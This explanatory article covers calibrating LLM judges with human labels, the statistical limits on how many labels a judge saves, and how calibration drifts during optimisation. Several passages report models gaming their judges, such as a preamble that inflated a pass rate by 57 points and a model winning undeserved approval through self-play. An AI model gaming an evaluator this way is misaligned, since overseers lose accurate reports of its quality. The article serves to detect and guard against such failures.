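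Labels can change the ranking when they give the judge new information about the task. *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (2026) tested machine-written programs that grade how relevant a document is to a search topic. Sixteen labels per topic raised agreement with people by 0.096 to 0.166 on the alpha scale, and more than half of the gain came from the first four, one for each grade. Labelling the top three search results instead changed alpha by at most 0.031. The written guidelines probably left the boundaries between grades unclear, and an example of each grade helped clarify them.

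Adding judges can quickly increase the number of human labels needed. Seven judges that each answer yes or no can produce 128 combinations of verdicts, so 100 labels can't include an example of every combination. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (Zhu, Xie and Rao, 2026) compared learning a separate prediction for each combination with simpler methods such as averaging. The simpler methods had lower error in 16 of 20 tests, and the difference was statistically clear in 11. In artificial data where the right answer depended on a particular pattern across six judges, learning separate predictions did better once there were enough labels to cover the combinations.

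Zhu and colleagues also point out that a team needs separate labels for choosing which judges to try, fitting the method that combines them, and deciding which version to use.

### How many labels a judge can save

The value of PPI depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's scores and the human ones. If people label n outputs at random out of N that the judge has scored, the result is about as precise as

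effective labels = n / (1 − ρ² × (1 − n/N))

human labels without a judge. In the essay example, the correction made 30 labels per topic worth about 47. Arawjo suggests using a judge for this purpose only if ρ² is at least 0.4, and considers one below 0.2 not worth the trouble.

A judge that accepts 80 percent of good outputs and 20 percent of bad ones has a ρ² of 0.36 when half the outputs are good. Combined with 10,000 of its verdicts, 100 human labels are worth about as much as 155 labels alone. If 90 percent of outputs are good, they are worth only about 120, because most of the judge's rejections are then mistakes. Out of 1,000 outputs, it rejects 180 good ones and 80 bad ones.

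Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that this is a general problem. With unlimited verdicts, the formula above approaches

maximum saving factor = 1 / (1 − ρ²)

For yes-or-no verdicts and a random sample of labels, no unbiased method can do better. There is also a proof that ρ² can't exceed 0.5 if the judge agrees with the true labels no more often than the evaluated model answers correctly. In that case, the judge can at best halve the number of human labels needed.

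A judge with 80 percent agreement can't cut the number of labels needed by more than half when it grades a model that is right 85 percent of the time. This is a problem for anyone evaluating a new model that may be better than the judge. In tests on MT-Bench and MMLU, judges cut the number of labels needed by less than half, except when leading models judged a much weaker one.

The limit is looser when judging is easier than doing the task. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the maximum rises to a factor of four. A reference answer or a detailed rubric might make the judge that accurate, but measuring its accuracy would still require labels.

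A high agreement rate doesn't guarantee that a judge will reduce the number of human labels needed. Suppose a model is right 90 percent of the time and the judge accepts 90 percent of its answers at random. The judge will agree with the human labels 82 percent of the time, and its pass rate will match the model's accuracy. But its verdicts contain no information about which answers are right, so even an unlimited number of them wouldn't reduce the labels needed.

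### Why a calibration expires

A correction is valid only while the judge's error rates stay the same. Suppose that when a loop starts, 80 percent of outputs are good and the judge has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3. The judge passes 78 percent of all outputs (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3), and the correction formula correctly gives 80 percent. If the loop then shifts towards a style that makes bad outputs more convincing and the FPR doubles to 0.6, the correction is no longer valid.

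| Situation | True share of good outputs | FPR | Judge's pass rate | Rate reported by the old correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At calibration | 80% | 0.3 | 78% | 80% |
| FPR doubles, quality unchanged | 80% | 0.6 | 84% | 90% |
| FPR doubles, quality falls | 60% | 0.6 | 78% | 80% |

In the second row, the correction makes the false gain larger, with the pass rate rising by 6 points and the corrected rate by 10. In the last row, a quarter of the good outputs have disappeared, but neither the pass rate nor the corrected rate has changed. Such an increase in the share of wrong answers a judge accepts is realistic, since one judge in Wang's training experiments went from accepting 22 percent of them to accepting 54 percent.

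A judge's error rates can differ between models even when nobody has optimised against it. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the judge, Mistral Large, scored it 12.7 points lower than Qwen. Correcting both scores with one shared set of error rates widened that gap to 33 points, with an interval from 19 to 49, which wrongly implied that Qwen was clearly better.

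The shared rates failed because the judge was much better at grading Qwen's answers than Gemma's. Its true positive rate was 38 points above its false positive rate for Qwen, but only 9 points above for Gemma, which is barely better than guessing. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false certainty but gave an interval more than 100 points wide. PPI++ with labels for each model's answers correctly put Gemma ahead, though it overestimated the lead at 14.9 points.

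A new version of a prompt or policy is also a new source of outputs, and its mistakes may be harder for the judge to detect. Labels from the old version can't rule this out. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) with labels on the new outputs still gives a valid estimate of their quality, because those labels measure the judge's error on them.

If a provider updates the judge model, the team can measure the new version's error rates on outputs that people have already labelled. The team needs new labels only when the outputs, the task or people's standards change.

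### Checking a loop while it runs

A team can limit the damage by comparing the judge's reported gain with the human one at intervals. A workable routine is:

1. Before the loop starts, set aside inputs that it will never use, and keep a copy of the starting version.
2. At each check, take some of these inputs and run both the starting version and the current one on them.
3. Mix the outputs and have people label them without knowing which version wrote each one or what the judge decided.
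4. Calculate the gain according to the judge and the gain according to people, on the same outputs.
5. Stop if the human gain has disappeared, or if the judge's gain is larger by more than chance can explain. Go back to the last version whose improvement people confirmed.

If people label old and new outputs together, a change in their strictness won't look like a change in quality. After stopping, the team can use the labelled failures to improve the judge, but it will need new labels to measure the result.

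Wahi's loops use a simpler alarm that goes off when the score on the training cases rises but the held-out score doesn't. Because the judge grades both sets, the alarm misses any trick that raises the judge's scores on both. Replacing the held-out score with one from human labels lets the alarm catch such tricks, but in a small sample the human score will often, by chance, fail to rise and set off a false alarm.

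The labels have to come from people, because LLM judges can share preferences that people don't have. When Mukherjee and colleagues combined more judges, the result moved closer to the judges' shared view instead of the human one. A second judge can be a cheap way to detect a problem, but its agreement with the first judge doesn't show that the first is still reliable.

Small checks detect only large failures. In the example where the false positive rate doubles and quality doesn't change, the judge's error in the pass rate shifts by 6 points. If the two sets of outputs are independent, a check needs about 740 inputs for an 80 percent chance of detecting this shift. For the same chance with 100 inputs, the shift has to be about 16 points, and with 30 inputs, about 30 points. Thirty inputs would probably have exposed the preamble that raised Wahi's pass rate by 57 points without making the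 system more precise, but they would usually miss a slow decline.

A team can get more from its labels by labelling outputs that the judge newly accepts, much as Mahmoud and colleagues did with rubric items. Suppose the judge rejected the starting version's answers to 30 questions but accepts the current version's. If people reject 20 of the new answers, most of the apparent progress on those questions is false, and the interval for the share rejected, 49 to 81 percent, is narrow enough to act on. Some of these errors would occur without any optimisation, because a judge whose verdicts vary at random will also newly accept bad answers. Running the starting version twice shows how many to expect.

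### How often to check

Published failures appeared at very different speeds. Zhou's model had learned to win undeserved approval after two rounds of self-play, while in the study by Goel and colleagues, the judge and a stronger model began to disagree after about 120 training steps. These experiments recorded when scores stopped tracking quality, but they didn't compare checking schedules. Fiedler's results support collecting new labels each time a model changes, but Fiedler didn't test how much a model can change before a calibration stops being valid.

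It therefore makes more sense to schedule checks by how much the system has changed than by the calendar. An early check is worthwhile because some exploits are easy to find. Good times for later checks are when the judge's score has risen sharply, when outputs have become noticeably longer or more uniform, and before a new version reaches users.

More frequent checks also leave fewer labels per check. A team that can label 400 inputs could run four checks of 100 or one of 400. Each smaller check reliably detects a gap of about 16 points, and the large one detects about 8. If a bad version would reach customers immediately, the four smaller checks are probably better, because the team can stop a gross failure early. If nothing is deployed until the loop ends, waiting wastes only computing time, and the single large check is more reliable.
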